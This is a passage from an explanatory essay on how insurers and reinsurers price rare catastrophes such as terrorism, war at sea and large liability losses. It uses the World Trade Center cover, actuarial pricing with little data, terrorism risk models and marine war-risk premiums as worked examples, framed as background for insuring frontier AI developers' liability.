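# How insurers price war, terrorism and other rare catastrophes, and what this means for AI liability

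## Insurance, reinsurance and the conditions for insuring a risk

Insurance is a contract in which a buyer pays a small, certain sum, the premium, and an insurer promises to pay for a larger loss if it happens. For car crashes and house fires, insurers set the premium from long records of past claims. Wars, terrorist attacks and nuclear reactor accidents are too rare for that, and a single one can cost an insurer many years' premiums. Insurers still cover such disasters, on special terms and often with help from governments. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, may pose a similar problem. If one of their systems caused a disaster, courts could hold the developer liable for a very large sum, and an insurer would have had no earlier cases on which to base the premium.

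### How insurers divide a large loss

In early 2001 the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey agreed to lease four buildings of the World Trade Center, including the twin towers, to companies controlled by the developer Larry Silverstein. The lease required Silverstein to buy liability insurance. After the September 11 attacks, the parties went to court over this insurance, and federal judge Hellerstein described in detail how it had come about in *In re September 11th Liability Insurance Coverage Cases*.

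Silverstein hired a broker, Willis. A broker acts for the buyer and takes the risk to underwriters, the people at an insurance company who decide what to accept and at what price. Only Zurich offered to write the primary policy, which pays first. The buyer bears the first part of any loss, called the deductible. Zurich quoted a premium of $1,033,581 with a $250,000 deductible and $692,569 with a $500,000 deductible, so doubling the deductible cut the premium by a third. The most that the insurer will pay is the limit, which in Zurich's primary policy was $2 million for any one occurrence and $4 million in total.

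That is very little cover for two skyscrapers full of people, so Zurich sold another policy on top, and Willis placed seven more layers with other insurers to bring the total to $1 billion. A layer is the part of a large loss between a lower and an upper amount, covered by its own policy or insurer.

| Slice of the loss | Insurers |
|---|---|
| Up to $50 million | Zurich |
| $50 million to $100 million | Gulf, Lumbermens |
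| $100 million to $125 million | General Star |
| $125 million to $150 million | U.S. Fire |
| $150 million to $265 million | Athena and two Great American companies |
| $265 million to $465 million | AXA, National Surety, Liberty Mutual, Ohio Casualty, Royal, St. Paul |
| $465 million to $900 million | ACE, Chubb, Gerling, XL, Zurich's Bermuda company |
| $900 million to $1 billion | ACE |

Suppose a court had awarded victims $300 million. The insurers of the first $265 million would have paid in full, and the six companies covering the next $200 million would have shared the remaining $35 million. Liberty Mutual had taken $50 million of that $200 million layer, so it would have owed a quarter of the $35 million, or $8.75 million, while ACE would have owed nothing.

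When several insurers share a layer, a lead underwriter commonly settles the price and wording, and the following insurers then sign for a percentage. Zurich led the World Trade Center cover, but the insurers of the higher layers negotiated separately, and some issued their policies only after the attacks.

The negotiations also show how an insurer limits its offer when it has little loss data. Willis's broker, Craig Simon, warned that underwriters would want at least five years of loss history and that the available records were "woefully lacking". Zurich responded with an exclusion, a term that removes a named cause or kind of loss from cover. Under this exclusion, Zurich would not pay the cost of defending lawsuits. In an email of July 17, 2001, Simon reminded the client that underwriters treated the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center as the largest foreseeable loss. The towers fell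 eight weeks later, and about 300 lawsuits followed.

All of this was liability cover, in which the insurer pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else. Silverstein had separately bought $3.5 billion of property insurance on the same site. *Paying the Price* (Kunreuther, 1998), a study of disaster insurance, calls property insurance first-party cover, because the insurer reimburses the policyholder's own loss, and liability insurance third-party cover. A property insurer can value the building in advance, whereas a liability insurer has to guess how many people will sue and what courts will award them. Even so, the property policies led to years of litigation over whether the two aircraft strikes were one occurrence or two, which determined whether the insurers owed the policy limit once or twice. Claims Journal (2003) reported an appeals court decision in favour of three insurers who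 said they owed it once.

### Reinsurance and accumulation

Insurers often take on more risk than they can safely keep, so they pass part of it on by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. McIsaac and Babbel, in *The World Bank Primer on Reinsurance*, expect that without it most insurers could cover only the safest ventures. Reinsurance comes in layers. In an example from Kunreuther, an insurer pays the first $50 million of claims from one disaster, its reinsurer pays the next $50 million, and the insurer pays anything above $100 million.

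To decide how much reinsurance to buy, an underwriter estimates the probable maximum loss, a figure that losses should exceed only with a stated small probability, for example once in 250 years. Bain's *Insurance Spirals and the London Market* explains how this estimate went badly wrong in London in the late 1980s. Reinsurers buy reinsurance of their own, which normally spreads a loss. If insurers keep half of a $100 million loss and reinsurers keep half of what reaches them, the insurers bear $50 million, the reinsurers $25 million, and the reinsurers' own reinsurers $25 million. But many London firms were reinsuring one another. A claim that a firm passed on came back to it through the policies it had sold. The firm then claimed on its next layer of reinsurance, and the cycle repeated until some firm's cover ran out. After the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in 1988, the claims in circulation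 reportedly came to some ten times the insured loss. Bain cites an estimate that certain syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, lost about £3.5 billion on this kind of business between 1989 and 1992.

Those firms had missed an accumulation, which occurs when a single event would trigger claims on many policies. Each contract looked like a way to shed risk. To see the accumulation, an underwriter would have had to know the terms of everyone else's contracts, which Bain thinks was hardly practical.

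### The specialist market

Brokers take many unusual risks to Lloyd's, which is a London marketplace, not a company. According to its publication *How the market works*, members put up the capital, which is the money that backs promises to pay. They form syndicates, and managing agents employ the underwriters who accept risks on each syndicate's behalf. At the end of 2022 the market had 77 syndicates and 52 managing agents. A syndicate formally exists for one year at a time. Its members usually continue into the next year but don't have to, so capital can leave a line of business quickly after a bad loss.

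The American counterpart is the surplus-lines market. An ordinary, "admitted" insurer holds a certificate from each state where it operates and is fully subject to that state's laws. NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* (2025), from the association of state insurance regulators, explains that if an admitted insurer fails, the state's guaranty fund gives policyholders some protection. Surplus-lines insurers face much lighter rules. They do not have to file their prices and policy wordings with the state, although some state regulation still applies to them, according to Insurance Journal's *20 Things to Know About Surplus Lines Insurance in 2020* (2020). That freedom suits an insurer that is pricing a new kind of risk and expects to revise its terms. Buyers have less protection, however. WSIA's *What is Surplus Lines*, a trade association's guide, says that three admitted insurers must generally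 refuse a risk before a broker may place it in this market, and that the broker must tell the buyer in writing that no guaranty fund covers the policy.

### Ten thousand fires and one earthquake

If an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $100,000 and each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a given year, it should expect ten fires a year, costing $1 million. If the fires are independent, the actual number will usually be within about three of ten (the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 3.2), and there would be more than twenty fires only about once in 600 years. An insurer with $2 million available is therefore fairly safe, and can charge each household a little over $100.

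Now suppose that the only danger is an earthquake, again with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, that would destroy all 10,000 houses. The expected loss is still $1 million a year, or $100 a house. But in 999 years out of a thousand the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it owes $1 billion. The standard deviation of its yearly loss is about $32 million, a hundred times the earlier $320,000. Premiums of $1 million a year would take a thousand years to add up to $1 billion. The insurer has to find the money somewhere else, and whoever supplies it will want a return, which pushes the price well above $100 a house.

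Insurers also learn slowly from experience with rare events. An insurer that sees ten fires a year will soon notice if its estimate of their frequency is wrong. But a century without an earthquake would be unsurprising whether the yearly chance was one in a thousand or one in three hundred, though the fair price of cover would be more than three times higher in the second case. Kunreuther reports that seismologists and risk assessors would therefore like records covering 100 to 500 years.

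Real risks lie between these extremes. House fires are mostly independent, yet the Oakland fire of 1991 destroyed 1,941 homes, and the New York fire of 1835 put most of the city's fire insurers out of business. An insurer doesn't need perfect independence, however. Berliner (1984), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability*, argues that a new risk makes an insurer more stable whenever it reduces the expected swings in the insurer's results relative to its premium income. A company exposed to European storms can gain by also covering Japanese ones. Insurers can spread risk this way only so far, because there are a limited number of them and each further division of a risk costs money. *Reinsurance for Catastrophes and Cataclysms* uses the word "cataclysm" only for losses that threaten reinsurers' own solvency, and argues that only broad securities markets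 or governments can absorb them.

### Berliner's criteria

A risk is insurable to the extent that it meets the conditions under which insurers can cover it at a price buyers will pay. The usual checklist of these conditions comes from a 1982 book by Berliner, who worked at the reinsurer Swiss Re. *Insurability in Microinsurance Markets* (Biener and Eling, 2012) sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What it requires |
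|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses come by chance, independently and at a predictable rate |
| | Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst single event |
| | Average loss | A typical event costs a moderate amount |
| | Loss exposure | The insurer can pool a large number of risks |
| | Information | Buyers do not know or control too much that the insurer cannot see |
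| Market | Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and buyers can afford it |
| | Cover limits | The limit is low enough for the insurer and high enough to be worth buying |
| Societal | Public policy | The cover fits society's values and does not encourage crime |
| | Law | The law permits the cover |

Sources count the insurability criteria differently. Biener and Eling have nine, while *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight and merges them into six. A more important difference is in how they define "loss exposure". Berliner originally required losses to be frequent, a test that every rare catastrophe fails by definition. Biener and Eling replaced this requirement with a large pool of risks.

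The list is more useful for identifying what makes a risk hard to insure than for deciding whether it can be insured. Berliner himself held that insurers can move the limits of insurability, for instance by choosing their mix of risks more carefully. Kunreuther adds that an insurer may be able to estimate a risk well and still decline to insure it, because no price both covers the insurer's costs and attracts enough buyers.

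The criterion of randomness includes predictability, which can fail when the odds themselves are uncertain. This uncertainty is called ambiguity. Roulette is unambiguous because players know the odds, even though they don't know where the ball will land. In a survey that Kunreuther describes, underwriters priced earthquake cover for a factory. When experts disagreed about both the probability and the size of the loss, underwriters asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times the premium they wanted for a well-understood risk. The published ratios come from only 54 answers across four scenarios, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

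### What the insurer cannot see

The information criterion covers two easily confused problems, which Kunreuther distinguishes with a numerical example. Half of an insurer's customers have a 10 percent chance of losing $100 and half have a 30 percent chance. The insurer cannot tell them apart, so it charges everyone the average expected loss, $20. Most low-risk customers, whose expected loss is $10, decline. High-risk customers, whose expected loss is $30, accept, and the insurer loses an average of $10 on each of their policies. This problem, called adverse selection, arises only when buyers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. If both sides are equally ignorant, everyone may buy at the average price.

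Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take less care once they are insured. If every customer starts with a 10 percent chance of losing $100, an insurer that charges $10 a policy covers its expected claims. If insured customers then take less care and the chance rises to 30 percent, the insurer loses an average of $20 a policy. A deductible helps because the customer still bears part of any loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists other remedies, including monitoring customers, tying the premium to each customer's own risk, and making cover conditional on safety practices. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

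A firm can have too little reason to take care even without insurance. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses parties that are judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages a court could award. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000. In Shavell's model, a party spends x on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident does harm L, the best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L. But a risk-neutral party that must pay whenever it causes harm, and whose assets y are less than L, minimises x + p(x)y. With $30,000 in assets and $100,000 of potential harm, it values each reduction in the chance of an accident at 30 cents on the dollar, so it spends too little on care. Such a party may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets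 of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

The shortfall is smaller under a negligence rule, because a party that takes due care owes nothing. Avoiding all liability can be reason enough for a firm to take due care even when its assets are somewhat less than the harm it could cause. If its assets are far enough below that harm, the firm will still choose to be negligent.

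Such a firm is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If a firm with $30,000 in assets bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have borne. The state can respond by making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but weakens the incentive to take care when they cannot.

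War, terrorism and reactor accidents do badly on most of Berliner's criteria. They can cause claims on many policies at once, the worst cases could ruin an insurer, and nobody knows how often to expect them. In war and terrorism, an enemy also chooses the time and place. Insurers have still sold cover against all three, which raises the question of what they do differently when a risk fails most of the criteria.

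## Setting a price when there are few past losses

An insurer that covers a disaster must set a premium, however rare the disaster is. Reinsurers price each contract separately. *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing* (Clark, 1996), a study note for actuaries, explains that a reinsurance programme is usually tailored more closely to its buyer than ordinary insurance is. An underwriter can therefore rarely take the price from a standard table and instead builds it from components.

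### The parts of a premium

One part is the expected loss, written E[L], which is the average yearly claim if the same year could happen many times over. Another is the cost of capital. The insurer needs an amount K on hand to pay a large claim, and the investors who supply it want a yearly return r for putting it at risk, on top of the interest it earns in the meantime. Commissions, salaries and other expenses take a share e of the premium itself. The premium P must therefore equal E[L] + rK + eP, which rearranges to:

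P = (E[L] + rK) / (1 − e)

Suppose that a port operator wants a $100 million layer of cover against attack, and that no attack in the past 30 years has caused a loss to the layer. For simplicity, assume that any attack serious enough to reach the layer uses up all of it and, for now, that the insurer holds the full $100 million as capital. Investors want 8 percent on that capital, and expenses take 20 percent of the premium. E[L] is $100 million times the yearly probability of an attack that reaches the layer, which is the only number still needed to set the price.

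### What 30 years without a loss can show

Fackler (2014), in *Rating without data*, discusses a reinsurance contract with no losses in seven years. Dividing losses by years gives an estimate of zero, which Fackler calls "undesirable" because nobody believes that the risk is nil.

A clean record rules out high probabilities. If the yearly probability of a loss is p, the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)^30. That chance is 97 percent when p is 0.1 percent, 60 percent when p is 1.67 percent, and 5 percent when p is 9.5 percent. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is therefore about 9.5 percent, which a common shortcut approximates by dividing three by the number of years. The record fits any probability from nearly zero up to that bound, so the expected loss on the layer could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost $10 million a year.

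An actuary can get a single figure using Bayesian statistics. The method starts with a prior, which gives a weight to each possible value, and adjusts the weights to fit the data. The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice when the prior should add little information. For the frequency of rare events, it has the same effect as adding half a loss to the record. After 30 years without a loss, the average estimate is 0.5/30, or 1.67 percent a year. A flat prior, which gives every frequency equal weight, adds a whole loss and doubles the estimate to 3.3 percent. Both priors are reasonable, and 30 years of data isn't enough to show which is better.

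Fackler's *Premium rating without losses* presents a different estimator for the same purpose, the "amended sample mean", which uses only the risk's own record and follows from principles that suit insurance practice. All these methods assume that the coming year will resemble past ones. If the port has doubled in size, or a new armed group has appeared nearby, 30 quiet years may be much weaker evidence about the coming year.

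### Why capital can matter more than the probability

At 1.67 percent, the expected loss is $1.67 million and the return on capital is $8 million. Dividing their sum by 0.8 gives a premium of about $12.1 million. Underwriters usually quote such a price as a rate on line, which is the yearly premium for a layer divided by its limit. Here the rate on line is 12.1 percent.

If better intelligence showed that the true probability was 0.1 percent, the expected loss would fall by 94 percent, but the premium would fall only to $10.1 million because the investors would still want their $8 million.

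The insurer can save much more by diversifying. Suppose it covers ten such layers, at ports so far apart and so different that their losses are independent, and holds $200 million for all ten. It can pay for two total losses in the same year. If each layer has a 1.67 percent chance of a total loss, the chance of three or more is about one in 2,000. Each layer now ties up $20 million, and its price drops to $4.1 million.

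| Yearly probability of a total loss | Premium if K = $100 million | Premium if K = $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.1 million | $2.1 million |
| 1.67% | $12.1 million | $4.1 million |
| 9.5% | $21.9 million | $13.9 million |

Cutting the capital to a fifth saves $8 million, compared with $2 million from cutting the probability to about a seventeenth. But if one campaign of attacks could hit all ten ports, the insurer would need up to $1 billion in capital, which is again $100 million for each layer. For a risk like this, an underwriter may learn more by asking what else the same event would destroy than by refining the estimate of how often it happens.

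That holds only while the probability is low. If the insurer holds $100 million of capital behind the layer, the expected loss exceeds the return on capital once the probability passes 8 percent. If it holds only $20 million because the risk diversifies better, that threshold falls to 1.6 percent, so knowing the probability matters more.

### Borrowing evidence from elsewhere

Insurers have several substitutes for a loss record, some of which help to estimate E[L] and others K.

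Exposure rating starts from what the insurer covers. It requires no past losses in the layer, according to course slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011). The actuary takes a curve showing how claims of a given type vary in size across the industry and works out what share of the total cost falls within the layer. Suppose the average claim is $25,000, but would be $23,000 if every claim were capped at $200,000 and $20,000 if every claim were capped at $100,000. The layer between $100,000 and $200,000 then accounts for $3,000 of every $25,000, or 12 percent. If the policies should produce $6 million in claims a year, the layer should cost $720,000. The slides recommend the method for the part of a layer above the largest past loss, which would be "free cover" if the price were based on past losses alone. The method works well for car accidents, where the industry has millions of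 claims from which to draw the curve, but for attacks on ports the curve would be largely guesswork.

Actuaries use credibility theory to decide how much weight to give a risk's own record. The estimate is Z times the risk's own experience plus (1 − Z) times the experience of related risks, where Z is between zero and one. In an example from BattleActs, a study site for actuarial exams, a record gets full weight at 1,082 claims, so 500 claims give a Z of √(500/1,082), or 0.68. By that rule, a port with an expected half a claim in 30 years gets a Z of about 0.02, so nearly all of the estimate comes from related risks.

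A Bayesian actuary might instead combine the port's record with those of comparable ports. If those ports had one loss in 100 port-years between them, and those years counted as much as the port's own 30 loss-free years, the estimate would be one loss in 130 years, or 0.77 percent a year. The result depends on which ports count as comparable, and the actuary has to use judgment to decide that.

### Sizing the worst case

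Probable maximum loss, such as the one-in-250-year figure, helps to set K, but it leaves out events rarer than the chosen threshold. If an attack on the port has a yearly probability of 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000, the layer's one-in-250-year loss is zero. An insurer that relied on this measure alone would hold no capital against a possible $100 million claim.

Scenarios avoid the problem because an insurer can estimate how much an event would cost without first estimating how likely it is. Lloyd's requires its syndicates to estimate their losses from a set of Realistic Disaster Scenarios. Lloyd's *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026) lists two marine, two terrorism, two liability and four cyber scenarios, plus an aviation collision and the loss of a major industrial complex. Each syndicate must add two scenarios of its own, covering its largest accumulations of risk that are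 not on the standard list.

Before reinsurance, a syndicate's loss in any standard scenario generally may not exceed 80 percent of the sum of its required capital and expected profit. After reinsurance, the limit is 30 percent. If that sum were $500 million, the syndicate could lose up to $400 million in a scenario, provided that reinsurance reduced its own loss to $150 million or less. Lloyd's also limits the larger, rarer losses that the usual one-in-200-year threshold doesn't capture. For syndicates that model their own claims, the one-in-500-year total may not exceed the one-in-200-year total by more than 35 percent.

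Scenarios protect an insurer only against events that somebody has thought to include. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Terrorism & Political Violence Business Panel* (2026) discussed new scenarios for a conflict between China and Taiwan, which the panel considered more relevant to political violence cover. A scenario also gives no expected loss, so an underwriter who knows what an attack would cost must still estimate its probability.

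### Building a terrorism model

Before September 11, 2001, terrorism insurers mostly worked without estimates of how likely attacks were. Gordon Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* recalls that supply and demand set the price, while insurers surveyed the security of sites and limited how much they could lose in any one attack. Woo worked at Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a company that builds catastrophe models for insurers, and his paper set out how a model might supply the missing probabilities. The model would estimate the chance that a year's losses exceed a given amount, without predicting the next attack. Seismologists can make the same kind of estimate for earthquakes in California, even though they cannot say when one will strike.

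Modellers begin with a list of targets. Woo has experts group cities into tiers and buildings into types, then rank them by their appeal to attackers. The experts consider symbolic value, fame, and the deaths and economic damage an attack would likely cause. Woo then assumes that each step down the ranking divides a target's appeal by a constant factor.

The next step is to consider the weapons. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from about 2013, describes 35 types of attack, from a 600-pound car bomb to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Complicated attacks need more people, and each extra person might give the plot away. If every member had an independent 20 percent chance of doing so, a plot by two people would stay secret 64 percent of the time and a plot by ten 11 percent. RMS therefore assumes that the authorities are more likely to stop larger plots. Engineers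 estimate the damage to buildings and people for each pairing of weapon and target, which is the part of the work most like modelling a storm.

The model also needs an attack frequency. Woo points out that large attacks do not arrive at a steady rate, because governments tighten security after each one. In his simplest version, security is either relaxed or strict. Under relaxed security, successful large attacks occur at a rate U. Each one triggers strict security, under which none succeeds, and security relaxes again at a rate V. Over the long run, successful attacks occur at a rate of UV/(U + V). If U is 0.5 a year and V is 0.25, it takes an average of two years for an attack to succeed and four more for security to relax, so there is one successful attack every six years on average. If strict security lasts twice as long, the average interval grows to ten years.

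Finally, attackers react to defences. Unlike an earthquake, a terrorist may seek out the weakest building in a city. The four men who bombed London in July 2005 chose public transport, which had minimal security, over a well-defended target such as a government building. RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) treats this as a typical case of target substitution. Woo models it with game theory: defenders concentrate on the most attractive targets, so attackers vary their choices and turn to less defended ones. In his equations, the probability of an attack on a target is proportional to its appeal raised to some power. When that power is below one, attacks are spread more evenly than if probability were proportional to appeal itself. Suppose there are four targets, each half as attractive as the one before. With a power of one, the first would draw 53 percent of attacks and the last 7 percent.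 With a power of one half, their shares are 39 and 14 percent.

If a port adds guards and fences, substitution may also move some of the risk to the port next door. An insurer that covers both ports would then find that its total expected losses fall by less than the first port's.

Nearly every number in such a model depends on judgement. The rival firm AIR Worldwide (2002) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then revise their own. For each terrorist group, its panels estimated how often attacks would occur and how they would be spread among landmarks. The method makes the judgements orderly and easier to check, but experts who share a mistaken belief can still agree on a wrong number. Woo accepted that subjective probabilities add to the uncertainty. In a paper submitted to the US Congress, *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*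 (Woo, 2005), he wrote that ambiguity about terrorism risk made insurers hesitant to commit capital.

RMS later looked for firmer evidence of frequency in court records. Thirty major plots in the United States led to terrorism convictions in the decade after the 2001 attacks, and the company used these, together with the few plots that the authorities had missed, to argue that the yearly number of attacks was "quite narrowly bounded". RMS sells the model, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its results also show how uncertain the loss from an attack remains. The model's measure of uncertainty was almost six times the expected yearly loss, and some simulated attacks cost nearly as much as the capital of the whole American property and liability insurance industry. Five urban areas accounted for 76 percent of the expected loss, with New York alone at 41 percent, so an insurer cannot easily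 offset its risk in those areas with policies elsewhere in the country.

Winnan's *Introducing terrorism HD modeling on the Moody's RMS Intelligent Risk Platform* describes a more recent version, released for property insurance in 2022, which covers about 10,000 high-risk targets in 18 countries. The earlier model listed 90,000 single attacks and combined them mathematically. The newer one simulates more than two million events, including several attacks at once. It gives rare events, such as the release of a biological agent, low weights so that the computer doesn't have to run millions of uneventful years. More computing power shows in finer detail what the model's assumptions imply, but it does not show whether attackers will behave as assumed.

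Insurers do not always pass the modelled cost on to customers. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) tracks policies that include terrorism cover at no additional charge. It also uses modelled losses to project how attacks would affect the federal backstop.

### How actuaries and underwriters price ambiguity

*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) used three postal surveys of American insurance professionals to measure how much ambiguity adds to the price of insurance.

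The first survey went to 1,165 actuaries, of whom 463 gave valid answers. In one scenario, a computer manufacturer wanted to price a warranty on 100,000 machines, each of which would cost $100 to repair. Each actuary named a price for when the probability of a fault was well established and a price for when it was ambiguous. Failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, meaning that all the machines failed or none did. The table shows the median prices as multiples of the expected loss.

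| Probability of a fault | Independent, known | Independent, ambiguous | Correlated, known | Correlated, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1.05 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 11.1 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

At a probability of 1 percent, the expected cost of the whole warranty is $100,000. With correlated failures, the median actuary wanted about $122,000 when the probability was known and $1.1 million when it was ambiguous. Each median comes from only 14 to 22 people. The six actuaries who refused to insure at all had all received questionnaires that included ambiguous probabilities.

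Some of them noted on the forms how they arrived at a price. One worked out an expected loss of $1,000, multiplied it by 100/70 and rounded the result up to $1,450. Another multiplied by 1.25 in the ambiguous case and by 1.0 otherwise, and labelled the difference "Conf factor".

The second survey went to underwriters at 190 randomly chosen companies and produced 171 completed questionnaires from 43 of them. The surcharges for earthquake cover described earlier come from this research. A $1 million loss with a 1 percent probability has an expected loss of $10,000. To cover liability for a leaking underground storage tank, underwriters wanted an average of $17,500 when both the probability and the loss were known, $27,000 when only the probability was ambiguous, and $32,300 when the probability was ambiguous and the loss was uncertain. They had instructions to leave out expenses and profit,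 but even the lowest of these prices was 1.75 times the expected loss. Across the three types of risk in the survey, ambiguity about the probability alone raised the price by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

Only 123 of 1,390 reinsurance and specialist underwriters answered the third survey, so its figures are weak evidence, but they agree with those of the earlier surveys. For a defective batch of products, with a loss probability of 0.5 percent, reinsurers wanted a premium of 1.7 times the expected loss in the clearest case and 3.4 times in the least clear. Kunreuther and colleagues also conducted interviews, and found that reinsurers would usually still offer cover at a higher price when experts merely disagreed about a probability, but tended to refuse at any price when they suspected there was something they hadn't been told.

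### Whether the surcharge is a bias

Standard economic theory can justify part of the actuaries' surcharge. Suppose the fault rate is either 0.5 or 1.5 percent, with equal chances. If failures are independent, the manufacturer will see about 500 or 1,500 of them, and the insurer will pay about $50,000 or $150,000. If the rate were known to be 1 percent, the insurer's bill would nearly always be within about $6,000 of $100,000. Because every machine shares the same unknown rate, selling more warranties does not reduce this uncertainty, and a cautious insurer should charge for it.

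The justification fails when all the machines break together, because the insurer then faces a single event. If that event is equally likely to have a probability of 0.5 percent or 1.5 percent, its overall probability is 1 percent. Yet the actuaries added the most to their prices in this case. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, concluded that these prices were inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

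The actuaries may have had good reason to distrust the 1 percent figure, because a "best estimate" need not be the average of what experts believe. If three equally credible experts say 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the middle estimate is 1 percent but the average is 3.7 percent. Errors about small probabilities tend to be lopsided in this way, since the true probability can be far above the estimate but never below zero. In the port example, the Bayesian calculation gives a median of about 0.8 percent and an average of 1.67 percent, and the premium should use the average. Even so, the actuaries' price for correlated failures would be fair only if the true probability were 11.1 percent, and nothing in the scenario suggested it was that high.

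Competition gives insurers another reason to charge more than their own estimate of the risk. Buyers usually choose the cheapest quote, which is likely to come from the insurer that has most underestimated the risk. Economists call this the winner's curse. Suppose five insurers estimate the chance of an attack on the port. Their estimates are right on average, at 1.67 percent, but have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The lowest of the five will average about 1.1 percent, so an insurer that charges its own estimate will lose money on the contracts it wins. To break even, each should add about 0.6 percentage points to its estimate, which would be unnecessary if they all knew the true probability.

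Kunreuther and colleagues describe a "safety-first" rule under which an insurer sets a maximum acceptable chance of insolvency and prices each new policy to stay below it. Managers have a personal reason to favour this rule, since shareholders can spread their money over many companies but a manager's career depends on one. Ambiguity about the probability of a loss makes the rule more expensive to follow. The insurer with ten ports and capital for two losses had about a one in 2,000 chance of running out of money, but if the true probability of a loss is 5 percent, that chance is one in 87. To bring it below one in 200, the insurer needs capital for a third loss, or $30 million a port.

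The two corrections together raise the price of one diversified port layer from $4.1 million to about $5.8 million. This 42 percent increase is within the range of the underwriters' surcharges for an ambiguous probability. The comparison is rough, because the underwriters were told to leave out profit and the sizes of the corrections depend on assumed numbers, but it shows that surcharges of this size can be rational. No similar correction explains the actuaries' elevenfold price.

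Part of the market's surcharge may also be unintentional. An actuary who is unsure adds a margin and passes the figure to an underwriter, who may add another without knowing about the first. If a reinsurer then adds its own, three margins of 25 percent nearly double the price. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries and underwriters should disclose their adjustments, so that a company can see whether it has charged twice for the same uncertainty.

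## Marine war-risk cover and its rapid repricing

The methods described so far estimate how likely a disaster is over a whole year. Marine war insurers depend much less on such estimates because they can reprice or cancel cover at a few days' notice. They don't know how often wars break out, but once one starts, they can stop charging the peacetime price.

Suppose a $100 million tanker passes through the same strait every week. In peacetime the risk of attack is negligible, but in wartime each passage carries a 3 percent chance of losing the ship. The underwriter cannot tell whether the chance of war this year is 2 percent or 10 percent. If war breaks out halfway through a fixed-price annual policy and the ship keeps sailing, the insurer has a 55 percent chance of paying $100 million in the remaining 26 weeks. A fair charge would be about $1.1 million if the chance of war is 2 percent and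 $5.5 million if it is 10 percent. If the insurer can cancel at seven days' notice, it covers only one wartime passage at the old price, and the fair charge falls to $60,000 or $300,000. The right to cancel therefore shrinks the gap between the two prices from $4.4 million to $240,000, even though the underwriter knows no more about the chance of war.

Once a war is under way, the underwriter has to judge the risk for only the next few days. Last week's attacks and the positions of warships are better evidence of that risk than a century of shipping losses. The shipowner bears the uncertainty about what happens after that, because next week's premium could be ten times this week's.

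### How a ship gets war cover

An ordinary hull policy insures the ship itself against storms, collisions and mechanical failures but excludes war. Owners buy a separate war policy, which covers seizure of the ship and damage from missiles, mines and sabotage, according to PropertyCasualty360's *What is War Risk Coverage*. The cargo and the owner's liabilities, for example to injured crew, each need separate war cover.

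Hull war policies usually run for a year. The premium is typically hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *US, UK and Israeli ships charged three times more than others* in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. That is a small sum for a ship that may be worth $100 million or more, but the owner has to pay extra to enter the most dangerous waters.

London's Joint War Committee, a group of underwriters from Lloyd's and from insurance companies outside it, takes advice from a security firm and publishes a list of areas where ships face a heightened risk of war, terrorism or piracy. The committee last reviewed the list in September 2026. According to the Lloyd's Market Association, more than 250 ships had been hit in the Black Sea since August, which required listing the whole sea except the territorial waters of neighbouring countries not at war.

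Underwriters and brokers, not the committee, negotiate rates ship by ship. But when the committee lists an area, it still affects what owners pay, because underwriters may then charge an additional premium for entering it. They don't have to, but Lloyd's List notes that they can charge as much as they see fit.

An owner who wants to send a ship into a listed area notifies the insurer, usually 48 to 72 hours ahead. The underwriter quotes an additional premium as a percentage of the ship's insured value, typically for seven days or a single transit. Owners normally have 24 hours to accept a quote, but in March 2026 they had only 12 for the Strait of Hormuz (Jackson, 2026, *Ship insurers juggle war risks for perilous Gulf route*). If the ship stays longer than the agreed period, the owner has to pay again. At 1 percent for seven days, three weeks in the area cost 3 percent of the ship's value.

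Insurers can also cancel the annual policy, with seven days' notice under London wordings and 48 hours' notice under American ones. They usually then offer to reinstate it at a new rate. Cancelling gives underwriters time to reassess the risk and does not mean they are leaving the market, according to Dorothea Ioannou, chief executive of the marine insurer American Club, in an interview for *War cover available for Hormuz trades but transit challenges remain* (Lin, 2026). A separate clause ends cover automatically if war breaks out between major powers.

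### What moves a quote

Underwriters consider a ship's flag, owner, type, size, speed and cargo. In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, ships with American, British or Israeli links paid three times as much as others, because underwriters thought Iran might single them out.

Rates also depend on the route. Lloyd's List reported rates of 0.5 to 1 percent for ships spending seven days in the Persian Gulf without passing through the Strait of Hormuz, and 1.5 to 3 percent for ships that passed through it. The rate was 0.3 to 0.5 percent for ports just outside the strait, such as Fujairah.

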